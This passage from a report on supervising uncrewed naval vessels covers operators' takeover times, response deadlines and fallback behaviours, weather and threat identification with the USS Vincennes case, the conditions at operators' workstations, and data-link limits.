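Lynch and colleagues suggest a more prominent alert with a sound, and perhaps switching off the video during landings. They worked from one accident report and the advice of four experts. They also knew the outcome, which makes the right action look more obvious than it was at the time. Boats also move more slowly than aircraft, although the operator of a large vessel has to decide earlier because of its momentum.

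Adding people would not necessarily have helped. Five people were in the control station, and the spare pilot also called out "engine cut". The two pilots had divided the work, with one reading out the landing stages from the display while the other watched the video, until the grass drew both pilots' attention. For boats, a leader could require operators to read the automation's current mode aloud before overriding it, unless a collision is seconds away. This would guard against equivalent mistakes, such as stopping the engines when the boat is already turning clear.

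### What operators rely on

Lynch interviewed 11 people to find out what operators of uncrewed vessels use when they make decisions. Seven had operated such vessels, and four had worked on their development, trials or certification. The operators whose hours Lynch averaged had between 180 and 600 hours of experience each, apart from one who had far more. The interviews centred on an uncrewed vessel surveying a coast in parallel lines.

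Lynch sorted the answers using the Perceptual Cycle Model. About 53% of the coded remarks concerned information from the world, 32% concerned actions, and 15% concerned knowledge and experience. Display readings came up most often (105 times), followed by equipment and documents (86). Physical cues were among the least mentioned, as expected for people who work far from their vessels.

The counts partly reflect the questions Lynch asked, and a frequent topic is not necessarily an important one. Two people who coded a sample of the interviews agreed on only 68% of it before discussing their differences. Lynch also predicted likely errors at a control centre step by step and observed drone test flights. None of this was a controlled experiment on takeovers, so designers can learn from it what operators look for, but not how quickly they would regain control.

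The earlier review by Lynch and colleagues also points to the importance of displays. They searched for research on decisions shared between people and machines, and narrowed 932 results to 65 papers, including 18 on how automation affects human decisions. They found seven themes: decision support systems, trust, transparency, teams, the allocation of tasks and roles, accountability, and situation awareness. More papers linked decision support with situation awareness than linked any other pair of themes.

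The number of papers measures how much researchers have discussed a connection, not how strong it is. Only 58 of the 932 results came from the search for maritime work, so the map is based mostly on other kinds of machine. But the map does give a leader a reason to examine the display before blaming an operator for poor awareness.

### The stages of a takeover

In a takeover, the operator notices the alert, rebuilds a picture of the situation, decides what to do and then acts. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (Hoem, Veitch and Vasstein, 2022) examines one takeover through a two-hour online workshop with 12 people, including engineers, designers and mariners.

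In one scenario, a small autonomous passenger ferry on a city canal finds a partly submerged log in its path. It stops, holds its position and notifies the operator ashore. The operator can look through cameras on the ferry or on land, and ask the passengers what they see. The operator then switches to manual control and steers with a joystick.

The workshop identified several possible failures. The notification might not arrive, or the operator might misread the picture and mistake the log for a patch of weed. Even after making the correct decision, the operator could fail to notice that the ferry was under manual control, because the only sign was a message in the lower corner of the screen. Hoem and colleagues found that the control centre needed procedures, a consistent approach to alarms, an emergency plan and explainable automation.

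This takeover is easy in two respects. The ferry can wait safely on a sheltered canal, and its software detects that it needs help. A patrol boat may be unable to stop in a shipping lane, and its software may not detect the danger. The operator then has to notice the problem without an alert, which requires some awareness of the vessel beforehand.

### How long people take

*Foundation models on the bridge* reports that even simplified trials on highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds. Taking over in a real emergency can take much longer. For *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 ship's masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer, when from the master's point of view the ship had been running by itself.

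The masters estimated that in an emergency they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation. The longest estimate was ten minutes. Years of experience made practically no difference to these estimates. In their most stressful cases, they recalled taking 3.1 minutes when they had 8.1 minutes available.

The masters gave these times from memory, and the times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a desk would not need. But the masters also had a colleague to brief them. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's handover as effective, while only 18 rated the bridge's messages and alarms as effective. The operator of an uncrewed boat has nobody on board to brief them, so they may spend the time saved on the walk working out what the alarm means.

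*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulator experiment at NTNU on what makes takeovers harder. The 32 participants, some of them navigators and others video game players, supervised autonomous vessels, which Veitch's dataset for the experiment describes as ferries. Each participant dealt with one event that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves.

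People performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds available rather than 60, and without decision-support software. Monitoring for 30 minutes rather than five affected their boredom but had only a minor effect on performance. This is mildly reassuring, although 30 minutes is a small part of a watch. Neither group did better overall.

### The operating-envelope condition

A leader can use such timings to check whether an assignment is workable. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, propose a condition for letting an operator turn away from a vessel:

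response deadline > maximum response time

The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the vessel safe without help. The maximum response time is the longest the operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. Rødseth and colleagues suggest rough values of one minute for an operator who is awake but doing another task, and 20 minutes for one who is asleep.

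Each function of the vessel has its own deadline for the operator to take over, and the operator has to meet the shortest one. Steering might be safe for an hour while a failing generator leaves only five minutes. If the operator misses the deadline, the vessel falls back to a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping and holding position. Rødseth and colleagues avoid calling this condition safe, because a ship with a stopped engine is still exposed to the sea and to other ships. The research craft on Lake Erie, for example, was holding its position when the pleasure boat ran over it.

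The condition is useful only if the software can calculate its deadline and warn the operator early enough. Otherwise, the operator has to judge how long the vessel will be safe on its own, and so has to stay near the controls. Rødseth and colleagues concede that nobody can generally know what a person steering another ship will do in a complex situation. The calculated deadline is therefore least reliable in heavy traffic, where it is also likely to be shortest. Before relying on the deadline, a leader should find out how the developers calculated it and whether they tested it against people who broke the rules.

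### Four minutes to a collision

The patrol boat and the supply boat are two nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots, so they will meet in four minutes. Suppose the patrol boat's software raises an alert now and the boat needs a minute to turn clear. The times in the table are assumptions that the unit should replace with its own measurements.

| Stage | Operator following this boat | Operator busy with another vessel |
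|---|---|---|
| Noticing the alert | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Making the other vessel safe | none | 1 minute |
| Rebuilding the picture | 45 seconds | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| Deciding | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Turning clear | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 4 minutes 30 seconds |
| Time left out of 4 minutes | 1 minute 30 seconds | none: 30 seconds too late |

The turn takes a minute, so the response deadline is three minutes. An operator who is following the boat is ready to act after a minute and a half, but one who is busy elsewhere needs three and a half minutes and misses the deadline. The operator's skill and the boat are the same in both cases, so the leader has to change something else about the assignment.

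An alert at three nautical miles would come six minutes before the collision and give the operator five minutes to act, which is long enough even for the busy operator. But a circle with a three-mile radius has more than twice the area of one with a two-mile radius, so in evenly spread traffic an alert based on distance alone would go off more than twice as often. Most of the extra alerts would be for vessels that were going to pass clear anyway.

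Slowing the patrol boat helps only a little. If it were doing 10 knots, a supply boat on a collision course would close at 26 knots instead of 30, because most of the closing speed comes from the supply boat. The deadline would be 37 seconds later, leaving the busy operator seven seconds to spare.

The fallback would work in this encounter. If nobody had responded after three minutes, the patrol boat would still be about 550 metres short of the point where the courses cross, so it could stop there and let the supply boat pass ahead. Stopping would not help if the other vessel were approaching from behind or if the patrol boat were in mid-channel.

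A leader who wants to use the condition should time unannounced takeovers in exercises, including some when the operator is busy with another vessel. The calculation should use the slowest responses, because many takeovers will take longer than the average.

### Keeping awareness or recovering it

An operator who checks many vessels in turn, as in the MUNIN plan, cannot stay aware of all of them. If the operator spends 90 seconds on each of six boats, each boat goes unchecked for seven and a half minutes between visits. A contact closing at 30 knots covers 3.75 nautical miles in that time, so it could be too far away to cause concern at one visit and hit the boat before the next.

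Some researchers conclude that systems should help operators regain situation awareness when they need it, instead of expecting them to maintain it. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), a paper from TNO, proposes three kinds of help for a group of operators who share many ships. Software would divide tasks among the operators according to how much each can handle. It would also continuously assess the risk to every ship and prompt an operator to look again when the risk rose. The display would show the essentials first and the details later (progressive disclosure).

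Porathe similarly suggests a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop" display that appears automatically with an alarm. For the patrol boat, it could show the supply boat, the time to collision, which vessel must give way and what the automation is about to do. This would cover all three levels of awareness on one screen, and less urgent information, such as engine temperatures, could be shown later. *Foundation models on the bridge* adds that the vessel should take a cautious action, such as slowing down, to give the operator time to catch up.

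These are mostly proposals. The NTNU experiment is evidence for giving operators decision support, but its results with three vessels suggest that a leader should not assign an operator more vessels just because the displays are better.

The case for continuous awareness is that recovery usually begins with an alert, and the software can raise one only for a problem it detects. The craft on Lake Erie could not detect traffic, so it would never have alerted its pilot to any. The collision regulations also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. Alerting an operator only when the software detects a problem does not obviously satisfy that rule.

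To be able to intervene, an operator needs working controls and enough time, but does not need to follow the vessel every minute. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* goes further, concluding from the International Maritime Organization's principle that masters must be able to intervene that a person should monitor every vessel. But the organisation also accepts one master for several ships, which would make little sense if the principle required constant monitoring.

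An assignment can reasonably rely on the operator recovering awareness when the automation reliably detects the dangers in the vessel's waters, even the operator's slowest response meets the deadline, and the fallback does not create a new danger. A survey craft in the open ocean may meet all three requirements. If a vessel fails any of them, one person should follow it continuously and supervise nothing else.

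The same vessel may need both arrangements on one voyage. The leader can then schedule the takeover by position instead of waiting for an alarm. If a dedicated operator takes over three nautical miles before the fishing grounds on a boat travelling at 18 knots, they have ten minutes to build up a picture of the situation before the first difficult decision.

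## Sea, threat and the operator's workplace

A leader can schedule a takeover by position when the chart shows where the difficulty is. Takeovers for weather, traffic or enemies are harder to schedule because these move. The operator's conditions can also differ from the vessel's. A boat may be in calm water while its operator is seasick aboard a destroyer 50 miles away, or in a gale while its operator sits in a quiet office.

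### How the sea adds work

Bad conditions make a vessel need help more often and make each intervention longer. Utilisation is the product of the two, so modest increases in both can raise it substantially. If a rising sea takes the patrol boat from three interventions an hour of three minutes each to five of four minutes each, its share of the operator's time rises from 15% to a third, and three such boats fill the whole hour.

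Waves hide small craft from both cameras and radar. A camera two metres above calm water can see about three nautical miles to the horizon, but in two-metre waves it often sees little beyond the next crest. Radar picks up echoes from the waves, and the filters that remove those echoes may also remove a wooden boat. In darkness or fog, the operator loses the camera picture that would help check a doubtful radar contact. The rule that one of two crossing vessels must give way also stops applying when fog hides them from each other.

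The work of handling traffic grows faster than the number of vessels, because a turn that avoids one vessel may create a conflict with another. Ten vessels form 45 pairs that could conflict, and 20 form 190.

Shallow water limits a boat's options, and currents can make stopping dangerous. A two-knot current carries a drifting boat about 60 metres a minute, so a boat that loses power 300 metres up-current of a shoal has less than five minutes before it reaches the shoal. Currents affect slow craft most. The same current pushes a boat crossing it at 18 knots about 6 degrees off its heading, and a boat crossing at four knots about 27 degrees.

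Researchers have seldom measured how such conditions affect remote operators. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) found only eight maritime experiments and field studies that met its criteria. In one, by Li and others, a single operator controlled two civilian vessels. Time of day and the operator's experience affected performance and workload, but task difficulty had little effect on either. Experienced operators reported less workload but took longer, apparently out of caution.

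This seems to contradict the idea that bad conditions make the job harder. But in the simulator experiment at NTNU, operators did worse with less time and more vessels. Rough seas and heavy traffic may therefore harm performance mainly by shortening the time available and causing trouble on several vessels at once.

### When conditions keep changing

In *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments*, Dybvik, Erichsen and colleagues (2025) used the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks together, because they wanted a task that was as changeable as operating a ship but that anyone could learn quickly. Their 30 participants, 27 of them students, each played for four minutes at an easy level, four at a hard level, and four as the difficulty rose from easy to beyond the hard level. The game restarted automatically after a loss. Five alarms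 sounded in each session, and participants had to switch them off as fast as they could.

| Average result | Easy | Rising | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games played in four minutes (fewer is better) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Score per game | 8,031 | 2,640 | 1,629 |
| Reported stress, from 1 to 7 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Pleasantness, from 1 to 9 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Dybvik and colleagues got mixed results from scalp sensors when they compared the easy and hard levels. In the game that got harder as it went on, activity at the front of the brain was highest early and then fell, perhaps because people tired or gave up.

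Heart and skin measurements barely differed between the three conditions, although participants reported more stress in the harder games. The alarms and the prize for the best player may have kept their bodies aroused even in the easy game. A leader should therefore be wary of treating a steady heart rate as proof that an operator is coping.

Participants also switched off the alarms equally fast in all three conditions, even while they were losing game after game. An operator who acknowledges every alarm promptly may likewise have lost track of the traffic. Four minutes of Tetris is very different from a watch at sea, so these results are only a warning about what to measure. Late checks and unidentified contacts are more direct signs of trouble. Because conditions can worsen gradually, the leader should also decide in advance at what wave height or number of contacts the operator hands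 over a vessel.

### Risking an empty vessel

The leader may also have to decide whether a vessel should be out in such weather. *Unmanned survey vessel (USV) capsizes*, from CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting programme, describes a civilian case. The marine team warned that the weather was worsening, but commercial pressure led to a longer mission, which took the vessel beyond its planned limits. It capsized in busy waters on the way home.

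CHIRP asks whether the decision-makers accepted more risk simply because nobody was aboard. The answer is unclear from this case, since companies also press crewed ships to sail in bad weather. But with no crew in danger, the marine team lacked its strongest argument for turning back.

Navies are often right to accept more risk to a vessel with no one aboard, and being able to do so is one reason they want uncrewed vessels. But it is a mistake to ignore the risk to other people. A capsized vessel can drift into another ship's path, and its moving parts and live electrical systems may injure anyone who approaches. CHIRP adds that, under a recent IMO decision, state-funded rescue services need not recover uncrewed vessels, so a navy may have to send sailors to recover its vessel in the weather that capsized it.

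A vessel therefore needs two weather limits, one for what the hull can survive and one for what the operator can manage, and the lower limit should apply. According to CHIRP, the operations team understood the danger but the commercial team did not. The military equivalent might be an intelligence staff that wants six more hours of surveillance. The orders should name the person who can end a mission because of the weather, and the operator should be able to reach that person directly.

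### Threat, tempo and civilians

An enemy threat leaves the operator with less time to decide and less reliable evidence. An attacking boat at 35 knots covers two nautical miles in under three and a half minutes, and its crew may have behaved like fishermen until the attack began. In peacetime, an operator can often resolve doubts about a vessel by radio. An attacker may lie or not answer, but an innocent skipper with a broken radio will not answer either. When the tempo is high, new orders and reports arrive before the operator has dealt with the last contact, and jamming may interrupt the operator's view of the situation.

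When civilians are present, missing an attacker and labelling an innocent boat hostile can both do serious harm. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 boats that approach at speed are attackers, and that the operator judges 90% of each kind correctly. The operator will identify nine attackers but will also label 99 innocent boats hostile, so only 8% of the boats labelled hostile will be attackers. If 100 of the 1,000 were attackers, the figure would be 50%.

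Operators can reasonably take an intelligence warning into account, but people who expect an attack may start to see evidence of one in whatever the contact does.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Unlike a remote operator, they were on the ship they were defending, but they too judged a distant contact from screens and colleagues' reports.

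Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian aircraft also used. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from there, 27 minutes late. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after takeoff.

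The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's sensors had worked properly. Their recordings show the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code. But one crew member picked up a military code and attributed it to the airliner. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment was still receiving codes from the area of the airport. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea.

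Several people then became convinced they were tracking an F-14. The sailor who relayed information about air contacts repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort information to fit what they already believe.

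Conditions in the control room added to the tension. Guns were firing, displays flickered, and equipment fell as the ship turned hard at 30 knots. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, adds that a sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but overlooked it, which he blames on the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's delay.

Cox also gives a simpler explanation for the false report of a descent. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about the old number, he received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry found that no other aircraft shared the airliner's new number, but this does not rule out confusion over the old one. Both explanations could be true, because people who expected an attack had little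 reason to question a report that the aircraft was diving.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not decide the outcome, since the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal".

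Commander David Carlson, aboard the frigate *Sides*, saw the same aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and judged it to be an airliner. He did not pass on his assessment because he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information. Carlson's ship was not in the gun battle, which may have made it easier for him to interpret the data correctly.

For an armed uncrewed vessel, the leader can assign identification to someone who is not also running the fight. Before anyone authorises force, that person should check the contact's course and speed in the data rather than rely on a colleague's report. They should also have orders to speak up if they disagree, even with the crew of a better-equipped ship.

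### The operator's desk

The leader may be able to choose between a shore centre, a ship and a small mobile station, such as a vehicle, a tent on a beach or a small boat. Each makes different demands on the operator.

| Condition | Shore centre | Moving ship | Small mobile station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion sickness | Possible from a moving picture | From the ship, the picture or both | Low on land, high in a small boat |
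| Noise and vibration | Mostly conversation | Engines, waves and weapons | Generators, vehicles and wind |
| Heat | Air conditioning | Depends on the ship's cooling | Weather and hot equipment |
| Light | Easy to control | Often a dark room | Sun glare by day, a visible screen at night |
| Interruptions | Visitors and telephone calls | Drills and other duties | Guarding and moving the station |
| Personal danger | Usually low | Same as the rest of the crew | Often high |

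Researchers have measured seasickness better than most of these conditions. O'Hanlon and McCauley (1974) moved volunteers up and down in a cabin and recorded how many vomited within two hours. *Design ride control system using two stern flaps based 3 DOF motion* modelling, a study of a fast catamaran, uses their formula, which can be written as:

share who vomit = Φ[(log₁₀(a ÷ g) − μ) ÷ 0.4], where μ = −0.819 + 2.32 × (log₁₀ ω)²

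Here a is the average vertical acceleration, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the frequency of the motion in radians per second, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result to a share between 0 and 1. Sickness peaks when the motion repeats about every six seconds. At that frequency, an average acceleration of 0.15 g would make half of the people vomit, and half that acceleration would make about 23% vomit. If the motion repeated every three seconds at 0.15 g, just over a quarter would vomit.

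Nausea begins before vomiting, so an operator may be unfit for the watch earlier than the formula suggests. In the catamaran model, sickness rose with speed and sea state and was lower at the ship's centre than at the bow, stern or sides. The operator's desk should therefore be near the middle of the ship. Even people who do not feel sick must keep adjusting their posture. *Energy cost associated with moving platforms* links this to extra effort and possible fatigue, and notes that motion can hamper command, communication and navigation.

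Operators ashore can feel sick too. *Combined Method Comprising Low Burden Physiological Measurements with Dry Electrodes and Machine Learning*, a study of remotely controlled excavators, explains that working from an office removes noise and vibration, but that looking at a screen for a long time can cause motion sickness. This typically happens when a picture that fills a wide field of view rotates around the operator. The view from a rolling boat could have a similar effect. Software can steady the picture, but the operator then loses a sign of how rough the sea is, so the display should still show the roll angle.

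Heat is a particular problem in the Gulf. Pilcher, Nadler and Busch (2002) pooled 22 studies and found that performance was about 15% worse at 32°C or more, on an index that allows for humidity and sun. Szalma and Hancock (2011) pooled 242 studies of noise and found that its effects depended on the kind of noise, the task and whether the noise was continuous, so a decibel reading alone is a poor guide to those effects.

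Even short interruptions cause mistakes. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) had people follow steps in a fixed order and found that interruptions of about four seconds tripled the rate of sequence errors. An operator halfway through a launch checklist could skip a step after a visitor asks one question.

Sun glare can make a good screen unreadable. Suppose a screen emits 500 candelas per square metre, a typical brightness for a good laptop, and scatters back 2% of the light that falls on it. White areas would be roughly 150 times as bright as black ones in an office, but less than twice as bright in direct sun, where a faint radar contact would disappear. A hood or a closed vehicle solves this, though it may make the station hotter.

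People at small stations near the fighting also face personal danger. *Psychiatric Issues in Drone Operators*, a lecture handout by Sanderlin, describes local drone operators as having all the stress of the combat environment and usually less training than pilots of larger drones. The least prepared operators may therefore work in the hardest conditions. A leader who uses such a station should assign someone else to guard it so that the operator can concentrate on the vessel.

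### Safety, judgement and moral injury

Being physically safe should improve an operator's judgement in at least one respect, by allowing more time to gather evidence. The captain of the *Vincennes* believed that he could lose his ship and crew if he waited. The operator of an uncrewed boat can wait and risk only the boat, provided the commander has said beforehand that losing it is acceptable. This advantage disappears when the boat is protecting a crewed ship.

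The opposite worry is that distance makes killing feel like a game. When the Pentagon introduced a medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). But drone crews often see their targets in detail. *The Distance Paradox*, a Royal Air Force article about Reaper drone crews, discusses how this "visual intimacy" can make targets seem human again. Sanderlin reports that 88% of drone operators had watched targets die on live video and 54% had seen civilians die.

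Evidence on the psychological effects comes from aircraft crews and is mixed. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the records of 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, of whom 2,856 had operated drones. About 3.3% of the drone operators had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 6.9% of the other soldiers. After adjustment for age, combat experience and other differences, the operators' risk of a new diagnosis was 34% lower.

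They were also 35% less likely to have been screened for PTSD. Nelson and colleagues allowed for screening in their analysis, but some cases may still have gone unnoticed. Their paper also cites US Air Force surveys in which 10.7% of drone operators reported high distress and 6.2% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. Surveys of symptoms and records of diagnoses measure different things, so the 6.2% is not evidence that Air Force crews fare worse than Army ones.

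Besides PTSD, operators can suffer moral injury, which is lasting distress, such as guilt, shame or anger, after people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs, or feel betrayed by those they trusted. Many crew members of remotely piloted aircraft report guilt or shame about how they conduct operations, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *Mental Health Implications of the Remotely Piloted Aircraft (RPA) Career Field*.

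*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 370 people in such units. Moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible. Exposure to distressing events mattered about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. Leaders' support was linked mainly to weaker feelings of betrayal. It also changed the effect of events involving non-combatants, but did not always weaken it. The survey cannot show cause and effect, and people with the worst experiences may have left before it was taken.

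The operator's role may also matter. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chinese military hospitals, concludes that crews who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only observe. This is plausible, but the review relies partly on Nelson and colleagues, who put all drone operators in one group. The review also gives the drone operators' PTSD rate as 8.2%.

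Better evidence may come soon from a study required by the US defence act for 2026. It will cover PTSD, burnout, moral injury and other conditions among people who work with military drones, including those who analyse the video. According to Task & Purpose's *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*, the report is due a year after the act became law, which means December 2026. The study covers aircraft, so navies will still have to collect their own evidence on people who operate armed boats.

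These studies measured health, not the quality of decisions, so they do not show whether distance makes operators more or less careful. They do suggest that operators who are safe from attack can still be harmed. After a strike that may have hurt civilians, a leader should relieve the operator before the next demanding task and talk to them in person. The operator also needs an honest account of what happened and who made each decision, because they may otherwise blame themselves for someone else's choice.

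## Data links, controls and the reliability of the autonomy

Even a rested, safe and comfortable operator sees only what the data link delivers. The same link carries every command back to the vessel, so a fault limits both what the operator knows and what they can do.

### Delay and bandwidth

Latency is the delay between an event at the vessel and its appearance on the operator's screen, or between a command and its effect. At 30 knots a boat covers about 15.4 metres a second. If the picture arrives one second late and the operator takes two seconds to decide, the boat travels 46 metres before the operator sends a command. If the command then takes a second to reach the boat, the total is 62 metres, and the boat still needs room to turn or stop.

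Part of the delay comes from distance. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite, 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and down again. Satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's, cut this to a few hundredths of a second. But compressing the video, encrypting it and passing it through several networks can add more delay than distance, so a leader should have the unit measure the total. A sailor can point the boat's camera at a running clock and compare the operator's screen with a matching clock at the desk. Timing how long the rudder takes to respond to an order gives the delay in the other direction.

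In the 1960s, the engineer William Ferrell found that people who controlled a robot arm through a delay would make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make the next one. This works because the arm stays still between movements. A boat at speed keeps moving while the operator waits, so the nearest equivalent is to slow down. At five knots, a boat travels about ten metres during a four-second delay.

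Latency matters most when an operator is steering the vessel remotely, especially near a pier, another ship or a person in the water. A delay of a second or two hardly affects an operator who is supervising navigation and has three minutes to respond. For close manoeuvres, the leader can give control to someone nearby with a direct radio link.

Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second, and video uses most of it. If each boat has four cameras that each need four megabits a second, one boat needs 16 megabits a second and 24 boats need 384. A list of 50 radar contacts, updated every second, needs about a hundredth of what one camera does.

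In US Navy tests in April 2025, "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", according to a report quoted in Futurism's *Hefty Payload*. When a link fills up, pictures may become coarse, arrive late or freeze, so adding a third boat can worsen the operator's view from the first two. The display should show the age of every picture, because a frozen picture of an empty sea looks much like a live one. The leader should also test the link with all the boats connected.

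Sending only the contact list would save bandwidth, but the operator could not check whether a contact is a buoy or a swimmer, or notice one the software has missed. A reasonable compromise is to send the list continuously, along with low-quality video that the operator can sharpen for one camera at a time.

### Losing the link

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left US Navy boats drifting off California during a test (Jeans, 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*). The outage affected two dozen boats and halted operations for almost an hour (Marine Link, 2026). In a two-knot current, a boat without power would drift about two nautical miles in that time.

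Starlink advertises average uptime of more than 99.9%, which can still mean nearly nine hours of outages a year. The average does not show whether those outages last seconds or hours, and it does not cover a boat whose antenna is under spray or tilted away from the satellite. A network outage also cuts off every boat using the network at once, so a second operator on the same network cannot help.

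A backup link helps only when the fault that disables the main link does not disable the backup too. A second Starlink terminal on a boat protects against a broken terminal but not against a network outage, whereas a radio link to a nearby ship protects against both. Users of a company's network also depend on the company to repair it. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reports complaints from US allies who pay for the service and expect it to work.

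Underwater vehicles routinely lose contact with their operators. Without radio or a cable, a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second. At a range of ten kilometres, an operator would wait about 13 seconds for a reply. Acoustic links also often carry only a few kilobits a second. At five kilobits a second, a one-megabyte sonar image would take about 27 minutes to send, and an enemy could detect the vehicle by hearing the transmission.

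Most underwater vehicles send short status messages or nothing until they surface. A glider that dives for six hours and then spends 15 minutes at the surface is out of radio contact for 96% of its mission. Its operator works in bursts, reading new data and writing new orders for the glider before the next dive. The leader should schedule operators for these periods and stagger the vehicles' surfacing times. The operators' own orders should also state how late a vehicle can be before they report it missing.

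### What the vessel does without the operator

Because links fail, every uncrewed vessel needs a preset behaviour for when it loses contact. None is safe everywhere.

| Preset behaviour | Where it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and hold position | Open water with little traffic | Blocking a channel, or drifting if the engine fails |
| Continue the mission | A survey in an empty area | Following orders that no longer fit the situation |
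| Go back along its track | A known patch of jamming or poor coverage | Meeting traffic that has since moved in |
| Go to a meeting point | A vessel with a support ship | Surprising people who do not expect it |

While a vessel is out of contact, its operators cannot control it, though they can warn nearby ships or send another vessel. In practice, control has passed to whoever chose the preset. An advance control directive could record that choice and who approved it, but the right preset may change several times in a voyage, so the operator should be able to change it and should check it before the vessel enters each new area.

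The leader also needs to know how long the vessel waits before it treats the link as lost. A vessel that waits two seconds may stop at every brief gap, while one that waits 30 seconds at 30 knots covers 460 metres with nobody able to intervene. Reconnecting is also risky because a "turn right" order that arrives two minutes late may turn the boat into danger. Commands should expire after a few seconds, and after reconnecting the vessel should report what it is doing before it accepts new commands.

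The use of force requires a separate rule. The orders must specify whether a commander's approval of an attack lapses if the link then fails. When civilians may enter the area, the approval should lapse unless the commander has expressly decided otherwise.

### Recognising interference

Jamming drowns a signal in noise. Spoofing imitates a genuine signal, for example to make a vessel calculate the wrong position. In an intrusion, an attacker gains access to computers on the vessel or in the control centre. *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* cites a European project on autonomous ships in which cyber-attacks or connectivity problems made up 43% of the causes of loss that analysts identified. The figure is based on possible scenarios rather than recorded accidents, so it does not measure how often attacks happen.

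With nobody aboard to check, the operator's best defence is to compare sources that an attacker would struggle to alter together. If satellite positioning puts the boat a mile offshore, the radar distance to a headland and the depth of water should agree with that position. A sudden jump in position is easy to notice, but a false drift of one knot adds up to an error of only about 300 metres after ten minutes, so operators need to make these comparisons regularly even when nothing looks odd.

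Signs of intrusion include logged commands that nobody sent, unexplained changes of mode and a camera picture that repeats. Faulty software or a colleague's mistake can produce the same signs. The immediate response, even before the cause is known, is to stop relying on the doubtful source, put the vessel in a safe state by a route that still works, and tell the people responsible for the network. Specialists can examine the records later, unless a restart has erased them.

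### Modes, alarms and consoles

A control mode determines what the automation does and what a person must do. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two roles in remote supervision. A backup operator assesses incoming information and decides whether to take over, while a passive operator waits for the system to prompt them. The passive role is reasonable only if the vessel can detect trouble. The craft in the Lake Erie collision could not detect trouble, yet NOAA said it was monitored remotely every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*.

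Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes a trial of three modes of Rolls-Royce software that manages a warship's engines and electrical power. In the first mode, the software acts and informs the crew. In the second, it waits for a set period so that a person can veto the action. In the third, it acts only after approval. Experienced Royal Navy officers and other users tried the software on a simulated 8,000-tonne destroyer.

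Users found the software's actions mostly logical and its display clear when it only informed them. When they had to veto or approve decisions, they found the information insufficient and hard to interpret quickly, although only the extra buttons on the display were different. There were too few users for statistical conclusions, and they were trained on today's systems. Still, the difference makes sense, because judging a decision takes more information than following it. Moving a vessel from one mode to another changes the operator's job, so a leader who does this should check that the display supports the new job.

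The two modes also differ when the link fails. A vessel that needs approval will wait, but one that allows a veto may go ahead because it has received no veto. The leader should find out which mode applies, particularly for anything that involves force.

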